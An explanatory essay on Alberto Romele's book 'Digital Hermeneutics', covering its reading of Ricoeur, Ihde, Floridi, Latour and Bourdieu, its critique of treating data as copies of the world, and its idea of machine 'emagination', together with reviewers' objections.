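# Alberto Romele's "Digital Hermeneutics" (2020): its claims and their reception

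## What did the book set out to change in the theory of interpretation?

Alberto Romele's *Digital Hermeneutics* is a philosophical monograph that extends hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation scholars developed around texts, to data, algorithms and digital media. Romele was associate professor of philosophy of technology at Lille Catholic University in France when it appeared. Routledge published the 168-page book in October 2019 with a 2020 copyright date, so Romele (2019) and *Digital Hermeneutics* (2020) are the same work. It opens with an Overture, "The Idealism of Matter". Part I, "The Virtual Never Ended", has two chapters on what people can learn about the world from digital data, and Part II, "Emagination", has two on machines and imagination. A Finale, "The Indifferent Ones", covers ethics and politics.

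In the Overture, Romele argues with his own tradition, hermeneutics, and his argument is hard to follow without some idea of what hermeneutics had become by the time he took it up.

### From reading texts to "interpreting animals"

Hermeneutics began as a craft, with one set of rules for interpreting Greek and Latin texts and another for the Bible. Around 1800 the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher tried to bring these rules under one theory. Wilhelm Dilthey later widened the material to include letters, monuments, legal documents and other things people left behind, because historians cannot observe what people of the past lived through. He thought that interpreting such expressions was the proper method of all the human sciences. In *Digital Hermeneutics*, an article that shares its main title with the book, Romele, Severo and Furia (2018) describe this history as a steady widening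 and want digital data to be the next step.

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger treated interpretation as the way human beings exist, whereas earlier writers had treated it as something people do to difficult texts. A carpenter takes a hammer as a thing for driving nails without stopping to think about it, and for Heidegger this already involves understanding. His student Hans-Georg Gadamer extended the idea to art, history and conversation in *Truth and Method*. Romele and his co-authors use the phrase "interpreting animals" for this view of humans.

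The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur accepted much of this but disliked how Heidegger had reached it. Heidegger took what Ricoeur called the "short route", going straight to a description of human existence without discussing method. Ricoeur remarked that Gadamer's *Truth and Method* might have been better titled *Truth OR Method*, since it left readers to choose between the two. Ricoeur himself took a "long route", studying signs, metaphors, texts and stories, and borrowing tools from structural linguistics, before turning to existence. Romele also takes the long route, and he adopts two of Ricoeur's concepts.

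Distanciation is the step back that lets people examine what they are otherwise immersed in. Suppose a woman finds an angry letter she wrote ten years ago. The mood and the occasion have passed, so she reads it almost as a stranger would and notices assumptions she couldn't see when she wrote it. She is still the person who wrote it, though. Romele (2024) makes the same point in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, where distanciation means becoming aware of the biases that shape how one sees the world, without giving them up.

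The other is triple mimesis, Ricoeur's account of how stories work. Suppose a man misses a flight and tells his friends about it. Even before he speaks, the events have the makings of a story, because he and his friends understand goals, obstacles and bad luck (prefiguration). He then selects some of the events and arranges them into a plot (configuration). The story reenters life when one friend, having heard it, leaves home an hour earlier for her own flight the next week (refiguration). *Mimesis* is Greek for imitation, but D'Alessandris (2020), who reviewed the book for a journal of Ricoeur studies, stresses that for Ricoeur a plot recombines pieces of reality rather than copying it.

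Romele and his co-authors applied the scheme beyond the novel, to 70 publications in which researchers had used Twitter to study political opinion. They treated the collecting of tweets as prefiguration, the analysis as configuration and the conclusions as refiguration. Researchers who had collected only the number of tweets could do little except count them, so they ended up describing opinion as a mass total. Those who had kept the wording measured sentiment, and those who had kept retweets and followers drew networks and found opinion leaders. The conclusions each group could reach depended heavily on the data it had collected and on an idea of "opinion" it held before collecting any.

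### What Romele took from Don Ihde

Ricoeur wrote little about machines, which Kaplan (2006), in *Paul Ricoeur and the Philosophy of Technology*, finds surprising for such a prolific author. Romele turns instead to Don Ihde for ideas about technology. Ihde, an American philosopher, wrote his doctoral thesis on Ricoeur and later founded postphenomenology. Phenomenology describes how things appear to a person. Ihde added that some device nearly always stands between the person and the thing, and that philosophers should study particular devices. Heidegger, by contrast, had grouped all modern technology under one word, *Gestell*.

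Ihde distinguished four relations between humans, technology and world. Eddo Evink, a philosopher at the University of Groningen who reviewed the book, quotes Romele's version of them from pages 100 and 101. In an embodiment relation, the device joins the body and goes unnoticed, as glasses do after a few days. In a hermeneutic relation, the person looks at the device and reads it to learn about the world, as with a thermometer or a map. In an alterity relation, the device becomes the partner or opponent and the world recedes for a while, as in a computer game. In a background relation, technology such as heating or lighting goes unnoticed but sets the conditions for everything else. Ihde also wrote the relations as formulas. Embodiment is (self–technology) → world and the hermeneutic relation is self → (technology–world), where the brackets show whether technology is grouped with the person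 or the world.

Romele had already called Ihde's divisions untenable in *Herméneutique du digital* (2016). He argues that no device disappears completely, so the hermeneutic relation is the model for all the others. Anyone who wears glasses knows about the smudge on the lens and the edge of the frame, and the controller in a player's hands is a reminder that there is a world outside the game. These examples show only that transparency comes in degrees, which postphenomenologists can accept. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch member of the school, describes embodiment and hermeneutic relations as the two ends of a continuum.

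By 2018 Romele and his co-authors were making the point better, by distinguishing two senses of "hermeneutic". In the "special" sense, only technologies that represent the world and need reading are hermeneutic, such as maps, thermometers and flight instruments. In the "general" sense all technologies are, because every device selects. A telescope, for example, brings the stars closer but cuts out most of the sky. Evink credits both terms to Ihde, while the 2018 article more cautiously presents the distinction as a reading of Ihde, in whose work the general sense is only implicit. The distinction lets Romele keep the difference between glasses and a thermometer and still hold that neither shows the world unaltered. In the book he is close to an ally of postphenomenology, though he has since become a critic of it.

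### The "idealism of matter"

Romele writes in the Overture, in what he calls a "confession," that he began the project meaning to dismantle the hermeneutics of Gadamer and Ricoeur (page 2, as Evink reports it).

Romele objects that Gadamer's talk of dialogue hides a monologue, "the sole truth of the Event" (page 1). The 2024 chapter argues that for Gadamer, as for the later Heidegger, meaning breaks in from outside on two people talking or on the viewer of a painting, and the most they can do is get ready to receive it. Romele calls this "anti-interpretive" because it leaves interpreters with almost nothing to do.

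Ricoeur is the harder case because he paid more attention than any other major figure to the outward, material forms of meaning. The charge against him is that he took one concrete form, such as the written story or the document in an archive, and idealised it by letting it stand for every other carrier of meaning. Following Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, Romele credits such philosophies with seeing that whatever carries meaning also shapes it, but faults them for supposing that language was the only carrier or the pattern for all the rest.

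The 2016 paper gives two illustrations. When Heidegger discusses a hammer that is too heavy, he turns to the person hammering and what this reveals about human existence, and takes no further interest in the hammer itself. Ricoeur, in his late book on memory and history, defines the archive as the moment when spoken testimony passes into writing. Romele's counterexample is the *cante alentejano*, a traditional form of Portuguese song that UNESCO listed as intangible heritage in November 2014. An archive of written documents cannot hold such singing, and archivists now use sound, video and digital media to preserve it. Romele concedes that Ricoeur may have meant something wider by "writing" than marks on paper. Even so, a theory that does not distinguish a transcript from a recording cannot explain how changes in recording equipment affect the historical record.

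In the 2024 chapter, Romele reports a defense of the tradition. Ricoeur denied that language comes first in hermeneutics, since Gadamer opens *Truth and Method* with the experience of art, and the practical dealings with things that Heidegger describes extend beyond speech. Romele replies that even these non-linguistic cases follow a pattern taken from language, in which meaning passes along in a logical and linear order. This narrows the charge considerably, from the claim that these philosophers looked only at language, which is false of Gadamer on art, to the claim that they expected everything else to behave like a text. The narrower charge is easier to defend and is enough for what Romele wants to do next.

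According to Evink, Romele applies distanciation, or stepping back, to digital devices (page 11). People are connected to the world through digital equipment, but they can also step back and examine it, as they can look through a pair of glasses or take them off and look at them. Stepping back in this sense doesn't require a printed page. Romele proposes a "minor and pragmatic hermeneutics" (page 1) that covers images, websites, phones and algorithms as well as texts. It is minor because it deals with many particular things and gives up on a single sense of Being behind them. According to the 2024 chapter, it is pragmatic because the truth of an interpretation always depends on its context.

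### One storyline, one medium

Romele had already tried the argument on one concept, Ricoeur's narrative identity. Ricoeur used this concept to explain how someone remains the same person through decades of change. He argued that people connect the events of their lives into a story, and that they learn how to do this from the histories and novels they read. If the medium shapes the story, it should also shape the person, so a theory that is wrong about the medium will also be wrong about the self.

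Romele (2013), in *Narrative Identity and Social Networking Sites*, finds two limits in Ricoeur's model. Stories in the model are linear, with a beginning, a middle and an end, following Aristotle's *Poetics* and a Bible that runs from Genesis to the Apocalypse. They are also confined to one medium, the printed book, a point Romele owes to the Dutch philosopher Jos de Mul. Social networks fit neither description. People there present themselves in a collage of text, pictures and sound, and friends add to it without asking. Nobody writes a conclusion, and Romele calls Facebook "a book that is always missing the last page".

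Ricoeur had considered a similar objection based on experimental fiction. He held that no narrative fully escapes the sense of an ending, and that a novel that breaks the rules of plot still carries traces of them. Romele answers that online stories go further than any novel could, because they are free of the physical limits of a book. He cites the sociolinguist R. E. Page, who compared words such as "today" and "tonight" with words such as "yesterday" across several kinds of online storytelling and found the present most dominant on Facebook and Twitter. This is decent evidence about posts but weaker evidence about selves, since a status update is a small sample of how anyone understands a life. Romele also mentions Facebook's introduction of the timeline in 2011, which counts against his argument because it put users' scattered posts in order and made them rather like a single storyline.

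Romele keeps Ricoeur's concept of identity because the main alternative seems to him worse. Several media scholars had explained online identity with Judith Butler's theory, which holds that no core self lies behind a person's performances and that any coherence comes from other people's norms. Romele calls this view "savage" and Ricoeur's "temperate". Ricoeur allows very many versions of a self, but a person's body and the presence of other people limit them.

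The objection Romele takes most seriously comes from Ricoeur's own side, because Ricoeur was also advising people to try to see their lives as a unity so that they could judge them better. In 2013 Romele hoped to loosen the model without losing that ethical purpose. In the later *Digital Hermeneutics as Hermeneutics of the Self*, he separates the description from the advice. He keeps narrative identity as a description, suitably adapted, but says that digital technologies make the advice look doubtful, because models with many lines and many media are at least "less frustrating" for people today. This is a weak reason, since a standard may be frustrating and still be worth trying to meet.

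### Three senses of the term, and Capurro's earlier one

In the same later article, Romele separates three things he meant by "digital hermeneutics". In the deconstructive sense, already described, digital media serve as evidence against a theory that recognised only language. The epistemological sense concerns knowledge. A computer can process signs without regard to what they mean, which allows almost anything to become data but also obscures the context in which the data arose. Interpreters have to restore that context, working from what Romele calls the digital trace. In the ontological sense, which concerns what interpreters are, Romele asks how far machines shape humans as interpreting beings and whether some machines interpret too. He coins the word "emagination" for what databases and algorithms do together. The three senses correspond roughly to the Overture, Part I and Part II,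 while the Finale adds the politics of what he calls digital habitus. Evink and D'Alessandris both point out that the book's title can refer to interpreting digital things or to the interpreting that digital things do.

The term predates Romele's book. Romele and his co-authors trace the field to a 1986 article by Mallery, Hurwitz and Duffy on hermeneutics and computer understanding, soon followed by the first of several texts by the philosopher Rafael Capurro. Capurro's *Digital Hermeneutics* (2010) starts from the Internet's effect on how societies create, communicate and interpret knowledge. He builds on Heidegger and the Italian philosopher Gianni Vattimo, and warns against sliding from the view that people now understand the world digitally to the claim that the digital is what is real. His main thesis is that interpreters and technology have both become weaker. Interpreters are weaker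 because they are in a network that they only partly control. Technology is weaker because it has become a medium for human conversation and no longer resembles an engine driving everything from the centre.

Romele accepts the first half and rejects the second. He writes that online conversation now has the sole function of "feeding the beast", because whatever people say to each other gives algorithms data that makes them stronger. The disagreement owes a good deal to what changed in the nine years between Capurro's outline and the book. The two also differ philosophically, since Capurro works from the Heideggerian ontology that Romele wants to leave behind.

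Romele's contrast is a little too sharp, though. Capurro knew in 2010 that governments were filtering the network and that everything digital, including the human body, could be bought and sold. He also did not confine interpretation to humans. His list of topics for digital hermeneutics includes "autonomous systems of interpretation", by which he meant robotics, but he mentions them only in passing before returning to the Internet, while Romele gives half of his book to non-human interpretation.

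## Why does Romele deny that data copy the world or the person?

In Part I of *Digital Hermeneutics*, Romele argues that digital representations such as maps, statistics and user profiles never coincide with what they represent, although they belong to the real world and change what people do in it. He disagrees with two groups of theorists. When the Internet was new, many theorists described the virtual as a second world, where people could try out what was difficult or impossible in the real one. Later theorists held that nobody can tell the two apart any more, and the title of Part I, "The Virtual Never Ended", is his answer to them.

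### Floridi's definition of information

Romele's first opponent is Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, considers only information that reports how things are, leaving aside orders, invitations and music files. Information scientists usually defined such information as data plus meaning. Floridi divides this definition into three conditions: there must be at least one datum (at its simplest a difference, like a black dot on white paper), the data must follow the rules of some code, and they must mean something. He adds a fourth, that the data must be truthful. "The earth has two moons" meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, so on his definition it contains no information about the earth's moons. For Floridi, false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman, although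 a false proposition is still a proposition.

The truth condition also removes a paradox in the first detailed theory of this kind, by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap. They measured a statement's information by how many possibilities it rules out. A contradiction rules out all of them, so it counted as the most informative statement possible. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (De Medeiros, 2026) lists this paradox among the problems that motivated Floridi's theory.

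The two reviewers give different accounts of Floridi's view of information. D'Alessandris quotes him as holding that meaningful, well-formed data count as information whether they are true or false. Floridi does write that sentence in his 2005 paper, but only to reject it. Evink correctly gives the formula from page 27 of Romele's book as "data + meaning + truth", so the mistake seems to be D'Alessandris's, not Romele's.

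Romele objects that nothing is information until someone receives it in some context. A friend who gets the text message "usual place, eight o'clock" knows where to go, but a stranger would learn almost nothing from it. In their 2018 article, Romele and colleagues agree with the information-systems scholar Lucas Introna that data become information only when they are meaningful to a recipient. They criticize Floridi for defining information as meaningful and true from the start, so that he never has to ask how meaning and truth depend on context. According to D'Alessandris, the book also accuses Floridi of contradicting himself by admitting that all data need interpreting while treating information as meaningful without an interpreter.

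Floridi's best answer is the example of Egyptian hieroglyphs. Before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone nobody could read them, but people already regarded them as information, and the stone gave access to a meaning they already had. This deals with the alleged contradiction, because a text can have a meaning that its present readers have yet to recover. The example doesn't make meaning independent of all interpreters, since Egyptians once wrote and read these signs. But Floridi claims only that data can have a meaning independently of the person informed, which he separates from the stronger view that data such as tree rings have a meaning nobody gave them. He sets aside the question of how data get their meaning in the first place, which he calls one of the hardest problems in semantics, and Romele's question belongs there. Romele's objection shows that Floridi's definition doesn't explain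 how people come to be informed, but it doesn't refute the definition.

The book's other objection is ethical. Floridi holds that everything has some intrinsic value as information. Romele replies, in words quoted by D'Alessandris, that nobody could then choose "a human being over, for example, a web bot". Floridi (2002), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, describes the same thing at different levels of abstraction, which include more or fewer of its properties. Mary, for example, can be described as a particular person, a human being, an animal, or an information object, which is a bundle of properties and behaviours like a pawn in chess. Calling her an information object does not mean she is only that, and her value at that level may be "quite minimal". Brey (2008), summarising the theory, adds that other moral considerations can override this value.

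So Floridi can save Mary before the bot, though the choice then depends entirely on the other considerations and not on the minimal value. As D'Alessandris presents it, the objection also confuses information objects with semantic information, which Floridi warns readers against in the 2002 paper. Someone could accept his definition of semantic information, including its truth condition, and still think that bots have no moral worth.

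Floridi's most important sentence for the thesis of Part I is his adaptation of Hegel: "what is real is informational, and what is informational is real" (page 35). Taken literally, it means there is no gap between a record and the thing recorded. Romele was surprised to find much the same assumption in another thinker.

### Latour against Latour

Bruno Latour made his name by showing how much equipment and labour go into a scientific fact. In actor-network theory, which he developed with Michel Callon and others, society is a web of connections between people and things, with no separate level of "social structure" above them. Romele and Rodighiero (2020) argue in *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality* that Latour cared mostly about what digital data show of society, although a writer so interested in equipment might be expected to start with servers and slow connections.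 He did remark in a 1998 lecture that anyone who gets near computers finds "masses of cables". Sociologists had long chosen between studying a few people closely and surveying thousands in less depth. Latour and Tommaso Venturini wrote in 2010 that digital traceability ends this choice, since researchers can follow many interactions and still pick out what each one contributes.

Latour had reason to like what he saw, because it matched actor-network theory, which describes society without separate levels for individuals and groups. Someone who clicks from profile to profile on a site such as Flickr or Academia.edu likewise passes between the two without changing level. Romele writes (p. 53, quoted by Evink) that Latour attends to matter everywhere except in digital tools, because these "allow social reality to be seen as Latour wants to see it". The médialab that Latour created at Sciences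 Po in Paris made its pictures with tools such as Gephi, which displays data as dots joined by lines and so produces a network whatever society is like.

Romele criticises Latour with an argument from Latour's own *We Have Never Been Modern*, which says that modern people constantly mix nature and culture and then hide the mixing, a step Latour called purification. On page 58 Romele asks whether sociologists do the same when they combine social life with software and present the result as social life. Romele and Rodighiero add that if the digital observer stands outside the flat network, society has a second level after all, which Latour denied, but if she stands inside it, her view is as limited as everyone else's. Latour and his colleagues spoke of a "1.5 standpoint", which Romele and Rodighiero find as bizarre as the half-floor in the film *Being John Malkovich*.

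Latour saw more of the material side than this suggests. In *Beware, your imagination leaves digital traces* (2007), he calls the word "virtual" misleading and prefers a scale of traceability to one running from virtual to real. The version published in Times Higher Education, *Click era spawns a data-rich world*, mentions underpaid software engineers in Bangalore and children in China who earn a living by raising game characters to higher levels for resale. Latour also wrote that digital traces make "only some" material practices visible, in a sentence quoted in a critical blog post, *On Latour's Notion of the Digital* (2014). These passages show that he did not ignore matter, but they do not rescue the promise he made with Venturini, because a researcher still has to decide which traces to collect and how to draw them.

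### The digital trace

Romele proposes to call digital data traces. A hunter who finds a hoofprint knows that an animal passed, but has to work out which animal and when, and may be wrong. Evink reports that Romele sees the same style of inquiry in medicine and art history, and that he borrows Ricoeur's description of the trace as "the matrix of a difficult but possible epistemology" (page 77). Ricoeur wanted to avoid treating the trace either as simply the effect of a cause or as a sign of something forever out of reach. Romele likewise uses the idea against both people who expect digital records to turn sociology into a natural science and people who think we can learn nothing about human beings from such records.

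Traces become data only when someone selects and processes them. Following Rob Kitchin, Romele says data would be better called *capta*, from the Latin for "take", since researchers extract them (page 60). He also draws on the sociologist Noortje Marres, whom he calls "more Latourian than Latour himself" (page 61). In a passage that Romele and colleagues quote, Marres observes that people who speak of "data" tend to believe they can extract information from the setting that produced it, whereas a "trace" still refers to the device that detected it.

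Marres accepts that nobody can cleanly separate a digital method from its object, so she makes the question of where one ends and the other begins part of the study. For example, a topic may trend on Twitter because many people care about it, or because the platform showed it to people who then replied. A sociologist following Marres would investigate both possibilities, using older methods such as interviews alongside digital ones. Marres calls this "issue mapping" (page 63). Paolo Gerbaudo, whom Romele and colleagues also discuss, recommends close reading of a small sample, taking each post first as a row in a dataset, then as part of a conversation and finally as part of a wider social debate.

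### Three readings of six tweets

The 2018 study of 70 publications on Twitter and political opinion shows most clearly what goes wrong without such care. Romele and colleagues report that none of the publications argued that tweets are equivalent to opinions. They assumed it, and they differed over what an opinion is. The six tweets below and the three candidates for mayor are invented to show how much these differences matter.

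| Invented tweet | Sentiment score | Retweets |
|---|---|---|
| Adams wants to close our library. Shameful. | −1 | 0 |
| Adams on TV again with the same empty promises. | −1 | 0 |
| Third Adams leaflet this week. Enough! | −1 | 0 |
| Baker was wonderful at the school last night. | +1 | 0 |
| Baker answered every question I had. Impressed. | +1 | 0 |
| Costa is at the library at seven. Bring a neighbour. | 0 | 9 |

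A researcher who counts mentions ranks Adams first with three, followed by Baker with two and Costa with one. A researcher who adds up the sentiment scores ranks Baker first with +2 and Adams last with −3. A researcher who maps interactions finds none around Adams or Baker, but finds nine people passing on a message about Costa.

Each winner corresponds to a different idea of opinion, and Romele and colleagues borrow the names for these ideas from Robert Entman and Susan Herbst. Counting presupposes "mass opinion", the sum of individual preferences, in which every mention weighs the same, as answers do in a poll. Sentiment scoring is meant to measure "latent opinion", the lasting attitudes beneath people's passing answers. Mapping interactions is meant to find "activated opinion", which belongs to informed and organised citizens whom a campaign can mobilise. Even the count depends on whether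 the researcher treats every retweet as a tweet. If so, Costa has ten mentions and wins the count too.

Two studies that mapped interactions reached different results. Bastos and colleagues rejected the idea that well-connected hubs act as gatekeepers for political messages and stressed committed minorities instead, while Xu and colleagues found that central users led opinion.

A defender of big data could reply that researchers should collect everything and combine the methods, which is close to what John Mohr and colleagues proposed as "computational hermeneutics". Romele and colleagues answer that this approach can explain structures within and between texts, but not the social and technical conditions in which people write and read them. If Adams's supporters were mostly over seventy and did not use Twitter, no analysis of the six tweets would reveal it. The election result might, and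 some of the 70 publications did compare their counts with votes. A count that predicted votes well would be a useful measurement even though a mention is not an opinion. Romele can accept this, since he objects only to mistaking data for a copy.

### Habitus machines

Romele extends the point to persons, writing of "an inexhaustible gap between the self and its digital representations" (p. 50). In the Finale he considers how living with those representations affects people, taking his main concept from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

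Habitus is Bourdieu's word for the lasting dispositions that people acquire from their place in society, which families and schools pass on. It explains why members of a class make similar choices without anyone coordinating them. It is bodily as well as mental, and Bourdieu described how townspeople recognised a French peasant by his slow, heavy walk. It also shapes desire, so people tend to want what society already allows them to have.

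Romele calls the digital a "habitus generator" (pages 146 and 151) because it too assigns people a place and encourages them to want what goes with it. According to D'Alessandris, he writes that it "proposes images and imaginaries of our identities and desires", to which people partly adapt without noticing. Romele and Rodighiero cite the dating app Tinder as an example. Tinder used to give each user a desirability rating, which company insiders called an Elo score after the chess rating system, and it favoured matches between people with similar scores. Users therefore saw, and could come to desire, mainly people the system had placed at their own level. Tinder has since said it no longer relies on the score.

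Romele and Rodighiero think something similar happens wherever a service claims to be personal. The software breaks a person up into tastes and tendencies and groups these with other people's. A listener gets the songs that similar listeners played, so the recommendations miss what is peculiar to her. They call this "personalization without personality". They date the business behind it to 13 April 2007, when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick for $3.1 billion.

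They conclude that the digital is now closer to Bourdieu than to Latour, and they offer a "visual proof". Latour-inspired pictures join individuals with lines, while Bourdieu's charts of taste, like many machine-learning plots, have no lines and show only which dots lie close together. Pictures can look alike for many reasons, so the resemblance proves little by itself. They take a better argument from Boelaert and Ollion, who point out that the statistical technique behind Bourdieu's charts does the same job as some machine-learning programs, reducing many variables to a few.

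It is harder to show that algorithms form people than that they sort them. A class habitus takes years of upbringing, and Romele offers no comparable evidence about apps. In *Digital Hermeneutics as Hermeneutics of the Self*, he writes only that one might "reasonably suppose" that repeated contact with such representations has an important effect. He and Rodighiero say they deliberately leave out what users do to shape their own digital habitus. When a reviewer of the later article asked whether radio and television had already done all this, Romele agreed but answered that algorithms work in finer detail.

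In the same article he calls these systems "habitus machines" and contrasts them with Ricoeur's narrative identity. Ricoeur thought that people remain themselves partly through character, the settled habits by which others recognise them, and partly by keeping their word, which can mean acting against habit. Narrative identity, the story of a life, connects the two. Romele argues that Bourdieu's habitus and digital systems both cover only the habits. Suppose a man who has smoked for twenty years promises his daughter that he will stop. His purchase history predicts that he will buy another packet on Friday, but it doesn't record the promise. If he keeps his word, his profile will soon show a non-smoker but still contain nothing about why he stopped.

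Bourdieu would not have seen this as a loss, because he called the life story a "biographical illusion" and thought that only a sociologist, with methods for gaining distance, could reveal what people are really doing. Romele sides with Ricoeur. In *L'ermeneutica digitale si dice in molti modi*, Romele (2022) even describes the digital hermeneutics of the subject as an "anti-hermeneutics", because the systems work without regard to how people account for themselves.

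### Speaking freely to a profile

Romele uses "indifference" in two senses. On page 145, he means that people do not much mind how digital systems sort and steer them, and he calls this indifference "the most important affection in the present digital age". On page 158, he writes of the "indifference of the digital" itself, which processes what people do without regard to who they are.

Romele turns to Michel Foucault to find out what people could do about it. Foucault used the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, as a model of surveillance. He also argued that people in the West had learned to understand and express themselves by confessing, which gives power to whoever hears the confession. He contrasted confession with parrhesia, Greek for speaking freely, in which someone breaks the usual codes to say what she thinks is true.

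Speaking freely works only if somebody listens. Evink gives Romele's example of insurers or police whose algorithms have already marked a person as suspicious, so nothing she says makes a difference. Romele adds in a later article that algorithms treat what people say as symptoms of their tastes and behaviour. For example, the software would treat a furious post about an insurer's profiling as more data about an angry customer.

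Romele therefore puts his hope in institutions. Justice, he writes on page 158, requires "sociotechnical conditions for an ethos of distanciation", meaning that technology and society should make it easier for people to step back from the picture of themselves that they meet online. In the later article, he sees a risk of elitism in private tactics such as digital abstinence, and wants public institutions to take up what individuals and communities begin. He gives the European Union's cookie notices as a first, imperfect step, because they inform consumers and let them change some settings. The example is unconvincing, since many people click the notices away out of habit, without reading them. A right to contest a profile before a person with the authority to change it would suit his argument better, because people who speak freely would again have someone to listen to them.

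Romele does not expect any reform to make people wholly self-determining. On page 109 he calls human beings "essentially hetero-determinate", meaning that bodies, tools, culture and society shape them from outside, and he describes freedom as "a long and difficult detour" through these influences. D'Alessandris explains that for Romele a habitus is neither good nor bad in itself and does not strictly determine behaviour. People are freer the more consciously they face their habitus and the fewer decisions they hand over without noticing. In the later article, Romele suggests that algorithms could help by showing people how habitual their supposedly original choices are, but people would have to see their profiles first. The French journalist Judith Duportail had to ask Tinder for the data it held on her, and received 800 pages.

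## Can a machine interpret?

In Part II of *Digital Hermeneutics*, Romele asks whether some machines have interpretive agency, meaning that they can interpret for themselves. In chapter 3 he describes software in terms that philosophers had reserved for the human imagination, and in chapter 4 he argues that the human imagination is more modest than those philosophers supposed.

### From Kant's imagination to emagination

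In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant had to explain how general concepts apply to what we sense. Suppose a woman sees a ball hit a window and then sees the glass break. She does not see that the first event caused the second, and the concept of a cause alone does not describe anything she could see. Kant thought that the productive imagination connects concept and sensation by supplying a rule, which he called a schema. For causes, the rule is that one kind of event regularly follows another. Kant called this work "an art concealed in the depth of the human soul" and doubted that anyone would easily find out how it is done.

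Ricoeur moved the work of imagination from the soul to language. *Imaginative Machines* (Romele 2018), an article that prepared the way for chapter 3, starts from his view that people order their experience in symbols, metaphors and above all stories. Ricoeur compared making a plot to what Kant's imagination does with sensations. He also denied that anyone imagines from nothing. When the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis maintained in a 1985 radio debate that societies can create wholly new rules for themselves, Ricoeur answered that people only ever go "from the configured to the configured".

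Romele then assigns this work to machines. Ricoeur's thought allows for this, since he once applied triple mimesis, his three stages of storytelling, to architecture. Following the media theorist Lev Manovich, Romele defines software as a database plus algorithms. The database takes the place of Kant's sensibility because it holds the material, and the algorithms take the place of the understanding because they order it. Romele adapts Kant's line that thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind, writing that algorithms without a database are empty and a database without algorithms is blind. He calls what the two do together "emagination."

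One of Romele's examples is Year in Review, the video that Facebook made for its users at the end of the year. If a user had posted 300 pictures in twelve months, the algorithm might choose the dozen with the most comments and set them to music. Romele recalls that the first of these videos surprised everyone, because someone seemed to have made it just for them. After seeing a few more and talking to friends, people realised that the process was automatic.

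The example also shows a weakness in the analogy. Kant needed the imagination to connect sensations with concepts because they are so unlike each other. Facebook's engineers designed its database so that every picture already has a date, an owner and a number of comments in a form the algorithm can read, so people had done much of the connecting before the software ran. Programs that learn from raw pixels fit the analogy better, since they derive the features they use from the data.

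Romele also wavers on how much he is claiming. He says that the comparison is only an analogy, and he quotes with approval the philosopher Alva Noë's remark that computers can't think on their own any more than hammers can pound in nails on their own. Yet in the same article he says that humans and certain machines share productive imagination itself. The modest claim is easy to accept, because people have always done some of their imagining with tools, as when an architect thinks by sketching. But it doesn't imply the bolder one, just as Ricoeur could place imagination in novels without thinking that a novel imagines anything.

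Romele's bolder claim requires machines that do the arranging themselves, and he thinks they now exist. He writes that digital imagination "is taking an autonomous path" (p. 91, quoted by Evink). In his account, it was below human imagination in the early days of the web, was about level with it on social media, and is now overtaking it because algorithms learn from continuous streams of data.

### Evink's objection

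Evink finds the analogy between narrative and digital imagination less convincing than other parts of the book. Romele suggests that an algorithm orders data as a plot orders events, but he doesn't develop the comparison, and a few pages later he partly retracts it. He concedes that data mining and machine learning rely "on the correlation of heterogeneous data", not on finding plots or causes (p. 108).

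In his 2022 article Romele concedes more, saying that algorithms order data in space rather than in time. This matters because Kant's and Ricoeur's theories had time in common. Kant's schemas are rules about time, and Ricoeur defined a plot as a "temporal synthesis". Suppose the picture with the most comments shows a user's father a week before he died. The software may put it in the middle of a cheerful video, because condolences count as comments. A person telling the story of that year would know how the death changed the months that followed.

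Evink suggests saying instead that digital imagination differs from human imagination and outperforms it in several respects. This would preserve Romele's warning about governments that profile their citizens by algorithm, since the warning doesn't depend on the analogy.

Language models have since made the analogy look better, because they write stories with beginnings and endings. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) describes Liggieri's proposal to apply Ricoeur's three stages to these models. Data come first, the model composes a text from them, and a reader takes the text back into life. But Evink's objection was about method, and a model that predicts the next word still works from statistical regularities, even when its text has a plot.

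### "We have never been engineers"

Romele draws on the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss to argue that no one has the imagination Kant attributed to the artistic genius in the *Critique of Judgment*, which creates freely and obeys no concept. If humans did have it, they might have a higher kind of imagination that machines lack, even if software does what Kant's productive imagination does.

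Lévi-Strauss wanted to explain why invention seemed to stall for so long after Neolithic people developed pottery, weaving and farming. He concluded that there are two kinds of scientific thinking. He illustrated the older kind, which stays close to perception, with the bricoleur, or handyman. A bricoleur mending a chair uses whatever is in the shed, while an engineer gets materials and tools designed for the job. The description reminded Romele of his father's garage, which contains something for every household repair. Romele says that he can't hang a picture, but that he tinkers in the same way with words and ideas from the history of philosophy.

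Jacques Derrida replied to Lévi-Strauss that the engineer is a myth. Someone who owed nothing to inherited materials would have to build a whole language, and only a god could do that. Romele adopts this argument and concludes that humans, too, only recombine. But the argument rules out only an engineer who starts from nothing. It leaves a difference between someone who orders a new alloy for a turbine blade and someone who props up a shelf with a spoon. Romele accepts such differences of degree, since he distinguishes repetitive recombinations from innovative ones.

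Romele argues that the more people know about art, the more recombination they see in it, a conclusion he adapts from the philosopher of art Arthur Danto. He uses an imaginary sculpture to explain why a work can seem new. It shows Donald Trump lying on a red carpet, struck down by a meteorite, with broken glass beside him. Alice, who follows politics but knows little about art, has read that Trump wanted a transparent border wall so that sacks of drugs thrown over it would not hit passers-by. She takes the glass for the wall and the meteorite for a sack, and finds the work witty. Her friend Arturo has seen Maurizio Cattelan's *La nona ora*, first shown in 1999, in which a meteorite has felled Pope John Paul II on a red carpet, and he thinks the Trump sculpture is a poor imitation of it.

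Romele makes the same point about machines with *Gua-Le-Ni*, a video game in which players had to name the animal parts that made up a monster before it walked off the page. The game had about thirty combinations. If the monsters were made of millions of parts, each as small as a pixel, nobody could pick out the parts, and the monsters would look entirely new. A learning algorithm trained on pictures of animals could produce such monsters, and he doubts that the creatures people imagine depend any less on animals they have seen.

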